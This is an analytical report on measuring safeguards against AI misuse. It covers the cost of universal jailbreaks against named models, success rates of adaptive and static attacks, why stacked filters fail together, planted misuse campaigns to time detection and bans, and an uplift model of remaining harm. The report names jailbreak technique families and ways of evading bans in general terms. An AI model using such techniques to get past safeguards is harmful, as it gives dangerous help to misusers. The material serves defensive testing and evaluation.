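A filter that blocks everything does perfectly on all these measures, so they mean little without the refusal rate for harmless requests. That rate is also an average, so it can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose one harmless request in 1,000 comes from a biologist, and a filter refuses half of those requests and no others. The overall refusal rate is 0.05%, the same as Anthropic reported for its final design, yet the product is nearly useless to biologists. Developers should also report the rate for the professions most likely to set off the filter.

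### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost of bypassing the safeguards of four leading models (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Its researchers collected 67 techniques, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority and text encodings, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so they tried 1,000 at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had picked. All of the techniques are static, meaning the attack doesn't adapt to the model's responses.

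The team used these combinations to make 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for specific technical details, and half were more general but plainly harmful. To avoid running every combination on every request, the team first tried each one on eight requests per field and dropped it unless at least four succeeded. The remaining combinations had to succeed on half of 24 new requests before the team ran them on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of a field's requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

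| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely to work on Grok 4.5 as random ones, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But across the ten pairs of model and field for Grok and Gemini, the expert's success rates and those of random search had a rank correlation of 0.93. Low-effort random testing therefore seems to be a good way to find out which models and fields are weakest, though it seems to greatly underestimate how often an expert would succeed.

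#### What the price means

The $58 is what the team spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and several of those 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who stops at the first success, which is roughly

$$\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per combination}\times\text{combinations tried}$$

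They assumed that this attacker tries each combination on eight requests and spends about 100 attempts only on the promising ones. The cost is $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. An attacker who skips the eight-request check pays several times as much.

Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the fields differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest field, at $24. Under the more realistic method, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four priced fields. The leaderboard is therefore much better evidence about which models are weaker than about what a jailbreak costs. FAR.AI also writes that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field. The technical report doesn't support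 this, because it didn't require a universal jailbreak to work in more than one field and lists none for biology on Grok 4.5.

The $14,000 is not a measured price at all. If one combination in every 333 worked, 1,000 random tries would still turn up nothing about 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

After 1,000 failures, the team could be 95% confident only that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 work. Out of 100 million combinations, that could still mean up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The team converted this limit into a minimum cost of $14,200, which is the same for every model and field in which it found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it depends on how many combinations the team tried and not on how well each model resists jailbreaks.

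The automatic grading may also have missed some jailbreaks. Three graders, all running on a small OpenAI model, checked whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful details. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the graders counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. If they miss successes at random, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

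In biology, the graders missed 33% of real successes. A biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and would reach the 75% bar less than one time in ten. This may help explain why the team found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. But the 33% estimate comes from only 60 answers, and the true figure could be as low as 23%. The expert also found ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3, so the bar could be reached.

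Timm and colleagues call their test a minimal standard. A model that fails lacks defences other developers already use, but a model that passes isn't necessarily secure, especially since the researchers left out adaptive attacks because of the cost. The prices cover only what developers charge for using their models, not what an attacker who keeps losing accounts would have to pay for new ones.

### Counting single requests instead

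*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used adaptive attacks, in which a second AI model rewrites the request after seeing the target's reply. These attacks produced 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, the model on which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak.

Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from hate speech and bad financial advice to malware. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated the answer harmful. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 5% of the requests to Fable 5. Persuasive rewording without feedback succeeded on 0.4%, and static disguises such as encodings succeeded on 0.04%.

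The two results are compatible. Static attacks had almost no effect on Fable 5 in either test. FAR.AI was also looking for one attack that works on most requests in a dangerous field, while Franco's attacker could tailor each attempt to a single request, often on subjects that Fable 5's strictest filters don't cover. Across the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on every model, Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 21.7% of requests for misinformation but 0.28% of those about cybersecurity. A developer worried mainly about weapons or hacking would learn little from the overall average.

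The measured rate also depends on how many judges must agree. Fable 5's combined rate for those two attacks was 2.72%. It would have been 4.45% if one judge's vote had been enough, and 0.82% if all five had needed to agree.

The attack success rate also depends on how often a model replies. Fable 5 gave no reply in 44% of these attempts, compared with 9% for the older Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, the strongest attack succeeded about 10% of the time on both models. Fable 5's advantage against that attack therefore came almost entirely from replying less often. This still protects people, but testing only harmful requests can't establish whether the model also refuses more harmless ones.

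Newer models don't always do better. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, gave harmful answers to 8.19% of the same requests, three times the rate of Fable 5. Most of the change came from persuasive rewording, as harmful answers obtained that way rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so part of the difference may come from the attacker, and he didn't simulate the monitoring that either model has in normal use. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, but had about as many jailbreaks or more in every other field. A developer that carries over test results from one version to the next could easily miss such changes, which is a good reason for AISI's fourth step.

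AISI's own testers measure how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, but for biological misuse they needed 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of these findings, reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. Even a very large relative improvement can therefore leave a jailbreak within a day's work for an expert. The comparison involves only two models, and AISI limits it to certain kinds of request.

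### Why layer scores don't multiply

Suppose a request has to get past an input filter, the model's refusal training and an output filter, and that each layer misses 10% of attacks when a developer tests it alone. It is tempting to multiply the three:

$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.001$$

Only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But this is right only if an attack that beats one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next. If refusal training and the output filter each miss half of the attacks that reach them, the result is

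$$0.1\times 0.5\times 0.5=0.025$$

That is 25 times as many. Tests of each layer alone can't tell these cases apart, as a count of 1,000 attacks shows:

| Layer | Missed among attacks that beat the earlier layers | Missed among all other attacks | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | – | – | 100 of 1,000 |
| Refusal training | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Output filter | 25 of 50 | 75 of 950 | 100 of 1,000 |

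If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks overall, the three together could miss anywhere from 0%, if no attack gets past all three, to 10%, if the same attacks get past every layer.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give several reasons why layers tend to fail together. Filters built on the same family of models tend to miss the same attacks. If neither the input filter nor the output filter can process a language, an attack in that language passes both. And an attacker who takes over a component that the others trust may have only one layer left to get past.

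Some layers can't detect certain attacks. An input filter that checks the user's request will miss instructions hidden in a document that the assistant opens later. In an illustrative calculation by Darapaneni and colleagues, adding an input filter lowers the success rate of such attacks only from 80% to 76%.

A developer should therefore test the later layers on attacks that have beaten the earlier ones. It can collect attacks that get past the input filter, run them against the model, and test the output filter on any harmful answers that result. Anthropic did something like this when it measured how many harmful answers its output filter stopped after its input filter had failed to prevent them. Testers should also be free to adapt an attack to each new layer, as a real attacker would. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) warn in *STACK* that testers can overestimate a series of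 safeguards if they use attacks not designed to beat the whole series.

Few attacks get far enough to test the last layer. In the example, only 50 of the 1,000 reach the output filter. Even if it stopped all 50, its true miss rate on such attacks could still be nearly 6%, by the same reasoning that produced FAR.AI's minimum price. Switching off the earlier layers would give the testers more attacks, but most would be ones that those layers normally stop, which may also be the easiest for the output filter to recognise.

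Harmless users are better off when the filters' mistakes overlap. Two filters that each refuse 1% of harmless requests will together refuse 1% if they always refuse the same ones, but almost 2% if their refusals are independent. Filters that make different mistakes are safer, but together they refuse more harmless requests, so a developer also has to measure refusals for the whole system.

### Testing detection, bans and patches

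*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filters which judge one conversation at a time need support from monitoring across many conversations. It also notes that the test accounts were exempt from bans. That exemption makes sense for testing a filter, but it means the results describe an attacker who cannot be banned.

To test the response as well, a developer can plant misuse in its own traffic. A small team opens ordinary accounts and runs scripted campaigns without telling the reviewers. Planting the cases in traffic, rather than adding them directly to the review queue, tests whether monitoring flags them as well as how reviewers handle them. The team can avoid producing dangerous material by asking about a harmless subject that the developer temporarily treats as forbidden, much as Nikolić and colleagues did with school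 mathematics. But a reviewer who sees mathematics flagged will know it is a drill. To test the reviewers fairly, the team needs realistic requests, with harmless text in place of the dangerous parts of the answers.

The team should record when each campaign starts, when monitoring first flags it, when a reviewer confirms it and when the ban takes effect. The gaps between these times show where the delay is. If monitoring flags a campaign within an hour but no reviewer looks at the flag for four days, the developer needs more reviewers rather than a better classifier.

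Average detection times can mislead because they leave out the campaigns that nobody detects. Suppose the team plants ten campaigns for 30 days. Staff detect six of them, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 days, and never detect the other four. The average detection time is two days, which makes detection look better than it was. It is more honest to report that staff had detected 40% of the campaigns by day 2, 60% by day 3 and still only 60% by day 30. These estimates are rough because there were only ten campaigns, and the true share detected within 30 days could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

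The planted campaigns should also vary, since monitoring may be good at catching someone who sends hundreds of versions of a prompt but bad at catching someone who spreads a few requests over several accounts. A developer can raise its overall detection rate just by planting more campaigns of the first kind.

Some of the campaigns should run with every layer switched on, because complementary layers look useless when tested alone. The misuser who needed 40 harmful answers would have succeeded against either the filter or the ban alone, but the two together stopped him at 14. The number of harmful answers each planted campaign gets before the ban is therefore more informative than the number of days it lasts, because it reflects both the filter and the response.

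After a ban, the team should try to regain access with a new account. It can record how long this takes, how much it pays for new email addresses, phone numbers or payment cards, and whether anyone connects the new account with the old one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* gives bans a separate test for this reason.

Patching needs its own drill, in which someone gives the response team a working jailbreak at an unexpected hour and measures how long it takes until the jailbreak fails for ordinary users. That may be well after an engineer has finished the patch. Testers who haven't seen the patch then try variants of the jailbreak, while others check that old jailbreaks still fail and that refusals of harmless requests haven't risen. The drill could also include a partial shutdown. Anthropic might have learned from such a test, before the government's order, that it couldn't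 cut off only foreign users.

Developers publish very little about tests like these. Anthropic reports how often self-assessment agrees with another classifier, and OpenAI reports how many cases it refers to the police. Outsiders cannot learn from either figure how long misuse lasts before a ban or what share of planted campaigns the staff would catch.

Developers have some reason to keep detection times secret, since an attacker who knows that detection usually takes nine days can try to finish in eight. AISI already accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved, and a similar arrangement could work here. An outside tester could plant the campaigns, time the response and publish only whether the developer met its own requirement.

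## Estimating the harm that remains

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on how long a jailbreak takes to find (say, 50 hours) and how long a ban takes (say, nine days). It also depends on how many people will try to misuse the model, how long they will persist and what they could do without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues) describes how a hypothetical developer could combine these factors into one estimate of harm per year.

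A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer argues that the assistant adds less expected harm than a limit chosen in advance. The developer has to show that only one path to harm matters, that the safeguards keep the risk on that path below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The argument covers only misuse by novices working alone with less than $30,000, not by governments or organised crime.

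### Turning red-team results into days of delay

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of a misuser's project, in roughly the proportions a misuser would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the filters to it. A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests, and may reword them, take them in any order, search the internet and buy jailbreaks. Red teamers earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the model passes the test. For each red teamer, the developer plots the time spent getting past the safeguards against the number of requests answered.

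A universal jailbreak would distort this curve. A tester who finds one could get through the whole set in an afternoon. But a misuser has to carry out each step before he can use the next answer, and by then the developer may have patched the jailbreak. The developer in the example therefore patches after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The developer tests bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend too little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open but tells a tester when he would have been banned and adds time to his total. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for methods that testers can't legally use. If a misuser gets eight answers between bans and needs four days to replace an account,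 bans add half a day per answer.

The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the range it tested to estimate $E(r)$, the total time a misuser loses to the safeguards while getting $r$ answers.

### The uplift model

The uplift model converts lost time into harm. It extends the product of attempts, chance of success and damage by letting the chance of success depend on how long the misuser keeps going:

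$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage per success, $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the misuser spends time $t$ on it, and $f(t)$ is the distribution of the time misusers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success over patient and impatient misusers.

The developer needs three versions of $p(t)$. Experts estimate $p_{\text{none}}$, for misusers with no assistant, and use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate $p_{\text{pre}}$, for misusers with an unguarded one. The third, $p_{\text{post}}$, applies to the assistant with its safeguards and follows from the red team's results:

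$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

$Q$ is the number of requests a misuser makes per day with an unguarded assistant, so $r/Q$ is how long $r$ requests would take him. With safeguards he reaches the same chance of success, but later, because he also loses $E(r)$. Uplift is then the difference between the risk with the guarded assistant and the risk with none:

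$$U=R_{\text{post}}-R_{\text{none}}$$

The paper's printed formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$ where, by the paper's definitions, it should contain $p_{\text{none}}$. Anyone who copies the formula will compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one and conclude that any assistant whose safeguards cause some delay makes the world safer.

### A worked example

This example assumes ten attempts a year, each lasting 100 days and causing $1 billion in damage if it succeeds. With an unguarded assistant, which answers two requests a day, the chance of success rises by 0.1 percentage points a day until it reaches 10%. Without AI, the chance is 2%.

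If filters add half a day to a request that would otherwise take half a day, the misuser gets 100 answers in 100 days. An unguarded assistant would have given him those answers in 50 days, so his chance of success is 5%. If bans add another half day per request, he gets about 67 answers, which would have taken about 33 days without safeguards, and his chance falls to 3.3%.

| | Time lost per request | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
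|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 2% | $200M | – |
| Unguarded assistant | None | 10% | $1,000M | $800M |
| Filters | Half a day | 5% | $500M | $300M |
| Filters and bans | One day | 3.3% | $333M | $133M |
| Filters, bans and half the damage | One day | 3.3% | $167M | $67M |

The last row assumes that the damage halves with or without the assistant, as it would if networks were better defended, so the harm without an assistant falls to $100 million. If the damage falls only for misusers who use the assistant, perhaps because the developer alerts the police, the harm without an assistant stays at $200 million and the uplift is minus $33 million. An assistant could in principle make the world safer by exposing people who would otherwise have worked unnoticed, but a developer would need very good evidence to claim this.

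Filters and bans are substitutes here because the chance of success is assumed to rise in a straight line with progress. The first half day of delay saves $500 million and the second only $167 million. If the chance of success instead jumped from zero to 10% after 40 days' worth of progress, filters and bans would be complements, as they were for the misuser who needed 40 answers. Filters alone would leave the misuser in this example with 50 days' worth of progress and save nothing, but adding bans would leave him with 33 and remove the whole $800 million of uplift. Experts can therefore agree on how dangerous the finished project is and still disagree about whether bans are worth having.

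The savings also depend on how much patience varies among misusers. If half give up after 50 days and the other half after 150, the average is still 100 days, but filters save only $250 million, because the persistent half have more time than they need.

The shape of $E(r)$ has a similar effect. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the four people who answered all eight questions in the company's public challenge of February 2025 needed 50 hours on average. If a misuser spends 50 hours, or about six working days, finding a universal jailbreak that then works without further effort, he loses only six days out of 100, and the uplift is about $740 million. But the participants still needed at least three hours for the last question after answering the other seven. If every request takes three hours on top of the initial 50, the uplift falls to about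 $340 million. The hours needed to find a jailbreak, which testers usually report, may therefore matter much less than the effort of using it.

### How quickly the developer has to respond

An estimate made before release goes out of date when somebody finds a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep a red team working after release and recalculate the risk as results come in. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues describe the month as an arbitrary placeholder for however long a developer is confident it would need.

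A simulation of the worst case tests whether responding to a jailbreak within a month is fast enough. Misusers begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes every safeguard useless. From then on, each misuser continues from the point he has reached, progressing as fast as he would with an unguarded assistant. Averaged over many runs, the risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough.

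The published pseudo-code seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If a misuser's chance of success has risen from 3% to 5%, for example, the code would put it at 8%. If the graph comes from the same code, it overstates how fast the risk rises, which errs on the side of caution.

In the worked example, filters and bans slow a misuser to one day's progress every three days. Once a jailbreak frees him from them, uplift rises by about $6.7 million a day, from its normal rate of $133 million a year to $333 million after 30 days. Responding within a month is therefore fast enough if the limit is $400 million, but not if it is $300 million. A patch on day 30 stops the rise but doesn't reverse it, because misusers keep the answers they already have. The rate stays at $333 million until day 100 and returns to normal only on day 130, when the last attempt that benefited has ended.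 Altogether the jailbreak adds about $55 million of expected harm, or $1.8 million for each day the developer takes to respond, so even a developer well within its limit has a reason to act quickly.

The three months also start when the jailbreak appears, so a developer that learns of it ten weeks later has about three weeks left.

#### When a month is far too long

If an attack takes two days, the risk reaches its unguarded level two days after the jailbreak appears and stays there for the other four weeks of the month. Campaigns in which the AI itself breaks into networks can be this fast, but the uplift model leaves them out because it counts only attempts that last at least two weeks. Clymer and colleagues call fast threats an open problem. Under a sensible rule in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, the evaluator should record an upper bound for such gaps or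 openly decline to give a figure, rather than silently entering zero.

Safeguards that slow down each request do less against projects that need only a few answers. If a misuser has one useful question every ten days, safeguards that add a day to each request reduce the uplift only from $800 million to $709 million. He may also need the assistant only briefly. Anthropic expects novices to need dozens of requests over weeks or months to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in a short time and carry it out alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on a later report by the company, finds this quite plausible, because a project may be stuck on a single problem that one conversation can solve.

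### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose all of them so that any error overstates the risk, but this is harder than it sounds.

These estimates assume a fixed number of attempts, but *R-BED* argues that the likelihood of an attempt depends on the system and its controls. Strong filters may deter people, which would make the estimate too high, but a capable assistant may encourage people who would never have tried alone. If the assistant raises the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the uplift with filters and bans is $300 million instead of $133 million.

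Assuming that attempts are independent doesn't affect expected harm, which is the same whether ten misusers succeed separately or all together, provided each has the right chance on average. It does affect how bad the worst year is. With independent attempts, two or more misusers succeed in about 4% of years. If all ten depend on the same jailbreak, all ten succeed in 3.3% of years and do $10 billion of damage. A government may care about that difference even though it doesn't change the model's estimate.

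The model also includes only the assistant's effect on how much time the misuser needs. An assistant that helped him do twice the damage would raise the uplift to $467 million, and a jailbreak that made some of the assistant's answers worse would lower it.

Another assumption is that he makes the same requests in the same order as he would with an unguarded assistant. This can easily make the estimate of harm too low, since a misuser who loses a day per request will save his effort for the questions he can't answer elsewhere. If ten of his 200 questions provide half of the assistant's benefit, he can ask only those, lose ten days and have a nearly 6% chance of success, not 3.3%. The same assumption can make the formula give a negative uplift once safeguards add more than two days per request, because it has him keep using the assistant when he would do better without it. A developer should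 treat any negative result as zero.

Finally, the model assumes a fixed number of useful requests per day. The paper advises setting this number high, to be cautious. This works for the patching test, where a higher number gives the red team more answers before each patch. In the equation for $p_{\text{post}}$, a higher number makes the estimate less cautious if the other inputs stay the same, because each day of progress then needs more requests and every request takes time. With filters and bans, the uplift falls to zero at four requests a day and rises to $300 million at one.

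#### What counts as having no assistant

The baseline may be the easiest input to choose badly. Timm and colleagues point out that a misuser blocked by one model can look for another that will help. A developer that counts competitors' assistants in its baseline could therefore report no uplift. Anthropic avoided this in 2025 by assuming a baseline in which attackers had only the tools available in 2023, but it gets harder every year to estimate what a misuser could do with only those tools.

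### How much rests on expert judgement

The red team measures only one of the inputs, the time lost to safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the misusers' patience and their chances of success without AI. Experts also supply part of the estimate of how much bans hinder misusers, because that estimate is adjusted for illegal methods.

Tests of the unguarded model provide only indirect evidence about $p_{\text{pre}}$. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. But every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean that an attack is 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic says it finds it hard to infer from such results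 how much a model would help in a real project lasting months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found that AI improved people's results fivefold. The institute also asked for predictions of an actual trial, and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, did better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. A developer that surveys only specialists may therefore not be getting the best available guesses.

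Estimates of the starting risk also differ. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attacks by lone terrorists and estimates a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% under its own assumptions about AI. The relative increases are similar, at fivefold and sixfold, but uplift in deaths or dollars depends on the absolute figures.

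Multiplying guesses widens the range of the result. Mowshowitz reports that for novel weapons made by well-resourced groups, Anthropic's August 2026 report gives a 1–10% chance that a group makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that the attempt succeeds and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon then does harm. When the three are multiplied, the high end of the result is 400 times the low end. Mowshowitz thinks even the highest overall estimate, 1 in 50 per decade, is probably too low.

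Choosing a cautious value for every input can greatly exaggerate the risk. Doubling both the attempts and the damage quadruples the estimated uplift, and a developer that does this throughout will issue warnings that nobody believes. It would be better to publish the result for a range of values and identify which ones would put the risk over the limit.

### How developers have argued instead

No developer appears to have published a safety case of this kind with its own figures. AISI, which helped write the example, presents it as one possible way to connect safeguard tests to decisions. Researchers have taken up parts of the approach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also subtracts a baseline from expected harm, and multiplies the harm from AI by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface, lower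 for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download.

Anthropic's own reports come closest to estimating the remaining harm, but they mostly don't quantify it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it wasn't feasible to give confident figures for the risk from these weapons. It instead set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days and the most fundamental ones within weeks or months.

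One figure in the February 2026 report does fit the uplift model. Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In the worked example, having such a jailbreak one day in ten would raise the uplift from $133 million to $200 million, and one day in five would raise it to $267 million. But if a misuser can save up his questions for those days, he does nearly as well as with an unguarded assistant. Whether this level of availability is tolerable therefore depends on whether he can usefully ask more than a few questions a day.

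Anthropic reported that it knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months, but that those testers had found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had also given offline monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough, so it relied more on testers and hired investigators to learn of new jailbreaks. Testers' findings may become less reliable evidence over time. The safety case requires a red team that is better than the misusers, but Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that future misusers may be more sophisticated than any it can simulate with its current methods.

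The claim that safeguards will stay in place has already failed once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000. Few of them are likely to have been misusers, since they were there to give feedback on the model. But those filters were off for contractors when Anthropic made its February estimate, which called the risk "very low but not negligible", and red-teaming the filters would not have revealed that they were off.

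## What computer security research found about prevention and recovery

A developer that has estimated the remaining harm still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Companies faced a similar decision about their networks long before AI assistants existed. They can buy firewalls to keep intruders out, and they can make backups to recover from attacks that succeed. Economists and computer scientists have mostly studied this choice with mathematical models, but ransomware attacks have also provided evidence about what victims and attackers do.

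### How much prevention is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let $L$ be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. Let $v$ be the probability that an attack succeeds without extra security, and $S(z,v)$ the probability that it succeeds after the firm has spent $z$. The net benefit of spending is

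$$[v-S(z,v)]\,L-z$$

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Where that point lies depends on how quickly $S$ falls, and Gordon and Loeb worked it out for two families of functions:

$$S=\frac{v}{(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=v^{\alpha z+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much protection a dollar buys. In one of their examples, which uses the fraction with $\beta=1$, a firm expects to lose $400,000. Spending $100,000 halves that loss, and spending $200,000 cuts it to a third. The best choice is to spend $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. They proved that for both families the best amount to spend is always less than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Active Cyber (2026) still describes the model as a benchmark for planning security budgets.

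With the power function, the most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend money. If $100,000 squares the probability of a breach, it cuts a 50% chance to 25% but a 95% chance only to 90%. With $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing when the probability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Similarly, a slightly better filter may be a poor purchase for a developer whose current one fails against nearly every serious attacker.

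Gordon and Loeb left recovery out of their model, but it's easy to add. If backups halve the damage in the $400,000 example, the best amount to spend on prevention falls from $100,000 to about $41,000. Prevention and recovery are substitutes here, as they are when expected harm is calculated by multiplying attempts, chance of success and damage.

#### What the 37% limit depends on

The limit doesn't hold for every reasonable function, and Gordon and Loeb didn't claim that it does. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet all of their conditions and justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical requirement about smoothness, the justified spending could get arbitrarily close to 100%.

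This is because both original families have steeply diminishing returns. If each dollar instead removed $1.01 of expected loss until none was left, a firm facing a $10 million loss should spend $9.9 million. Willemson adds that there is no reason to assume either original family describes a real system.

The limit also assumes that the firm already has some security, so it pays no fixed cost to get started. If the firm in the $400,000 example first had to spend $80,000 on equipment that did nothing by itself, it should still invest, but its total spending would be 45% of the expected loss.

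Two other assumptions are bigger problems when the rule is applied to AI. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, because a decision-maker facing ruin shouldn't just compare averages. They also hold the probability of an attack fixed. *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) argues that such methods are incomplete because hackers change their strategy in response to a firm's investments.

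So a developer shouldn't treat 37% as a ceiling. The model is more useful for comparing the next dollar spent with the harm it prevents.

### Protection that depends on other people

A firm's protection may also depend on what others do. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, modelled a network in which each player can buy protection, such as a firewall, or self-insurance, such as backups. A player's expected cost is

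$$L(1-s)(1-H)+be+cs$$

$L$ is now the expected loss of a player with no defences. The player chooses a level of protection $e$ and a level of self-insurance $s$, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs $b$ and full self-insurance costs $c$. $H$ is the resulting protection for the whole group. Self-insurance works whatever the other players do, because $s=1$ removes the loss at any value of $H$.

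#### When the weakest player decides

In the weakest-link game, $H$ is the lowest level of protection anyone chooses. A city wall works this way, since attackers can enter at its lowest point.

Suppose each player expects to lose $10,000, full protection costs $3,000 and full self-insurance costs $5,000. If everyone protects fully, each pays only $3,000, which is the best result for the group. But if one player does nothing, the others have paid $3,000 and still lose $10,000. Protection beats self-insurance only if the weakest player's level is above

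$$\frac{L-c}{L-b}=\frac{5{,}000}{7{,}000}\approx 71\%$$

Even above that level, the group can get stuck. If everyone protects at 80%, each pays $4,400 on average, but no one gains by increasing their protection alone.

Protection also becomes riskier as the group grows. If each of the others has a 1% chance of doing nothing, full protection is the better choice with up to 22 other players. With 23 or more, the chance that at least one does nothing exceeds 20%, and self-insurance costs less on average. Real players may not follow this calculation. In a pilot experiment that Grossklags, Christin and Chuang describe in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, people were somewhat willing to experiment and rarely converged.

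When a misuser can choose between equally capable assistants, developers are in something like a weakest-link game. Fable 5 resisted FAR.AI's attacks much better than Grok 4.5 did, but a misuser who needs only what both models can do will use Grok. The closest thing to self-insurance is the precautions that potential victims take themselves. A hospital's backups, for example, work equally well whichever assistant the attacker used.

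#### When the strongest player decides

In the best-shot game, $H$ is the highest level of protection that anyone chooses, so one player can protect the whole group. Suppose ten players again expect to lose $10,000 each and self-insurance costs $5,000, but protection costs $6,000. The group should pay one player to protect everybody, for $6,000 in total. If each player decides alone, all ten buy self-insurance and spend $50,000 in total.

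Even if protection is cheaper than self-insurance, each player would rather let somebody else pay for it. Grossklags and colleagues' conclusion that protection is never stable in this game seems too strong. If protection costs $3,000, one player can buy it while the other nine do nothing, and nobody gains by changing. The protector would otherwise pay $5,000 for self-insurance or lose $10,000 without any defence, and the others already pay nothing. The conclusion holds if all the players have to act alike, but if they can act differently, the difficulty is deciding who pays.

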